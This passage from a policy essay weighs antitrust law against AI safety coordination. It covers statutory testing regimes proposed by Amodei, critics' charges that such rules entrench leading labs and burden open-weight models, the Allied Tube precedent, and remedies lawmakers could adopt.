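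This is a fair objection to a broad exemption. Four chief executives who could privately set the pace of AI would hold the kind of power Brandeis feared, even if they used it well. The objection also has some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled. But ordinary law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, and it does nothing to stop a careful lab from losing customers to a careless one. Refusing an exemption leaves the race as it is unless the government also writes rules.

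### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution, because labs that stop because the law requires it have not conspired. A statute would also change the payoffs in the two-lab example. If the government fined a lab $4 billion for skipping its tests, each lab would do better to run them regardless of what the other did, so neither would need to trust the other.

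Amodei has moved towards this answer. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. The November essay adds embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of development.

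Critics reply that such rules would protect the companies that can afford to follow them. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, compared what Amodei wants to America's unpopular motor-vehicle offices. Kahn answers that many industries thrive under safety regulation. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports the more specific charge that the safety campaign is meant to push aside American companies that favour open-source models.

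The critics have a point about the cost of testing. If an approval cost $50 million, that would equal about half a day of Anthropic's compute spending, but about two months of Moonshot's sales at the mid-2026 rate. A compute threshold would exempt small developers of ordinary models, but not challengers close to the frontier, which are the kind that restrain the leaders' prices.

Amodei's June proposal would be a bigger obstacle for open-weight models. It would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, and would let the government block or reverse a release. A developer cannot protect weights that it has published, and nobody can recall every copy. Unless lawmakers wrote an exception, the rule could amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. A ban might be right for a model that can design a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for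 one that had passed the same tests as its closed competitors.

Market leaders have manipulated safety standards to exclude rivals before. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the largest American maker of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code that most states followed. The company and other steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that *Noerr* did not protect this manipulation of a private standard. An AI standards body whose voting members came mostly from closed labs would be open to the same abuse.

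The leaders' commercial interest in a slowdown is harder to judge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for limits. Amodei writes in his essay that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that binds every developer tends to keep the current leaders ahead. But a limit that binds only the American leaders would help their followers, so a leader that wanted to entrench itself would not ask for one. The charge that leaders want limits in order to entrench themselves is therefore strongest against rules that restrict followers and open models more than their risks require.

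Lawmakers can reduce the danger without dropping the rules. They could base the duties on what a model can do, use public funds to pay for small developers' tests, and keep companies from controlling the body that sets the standard. Competition authorities could advise on each rule before it takes effect, which would be a better use of their knowledge than asking them to judge how likely a catastrophe is.
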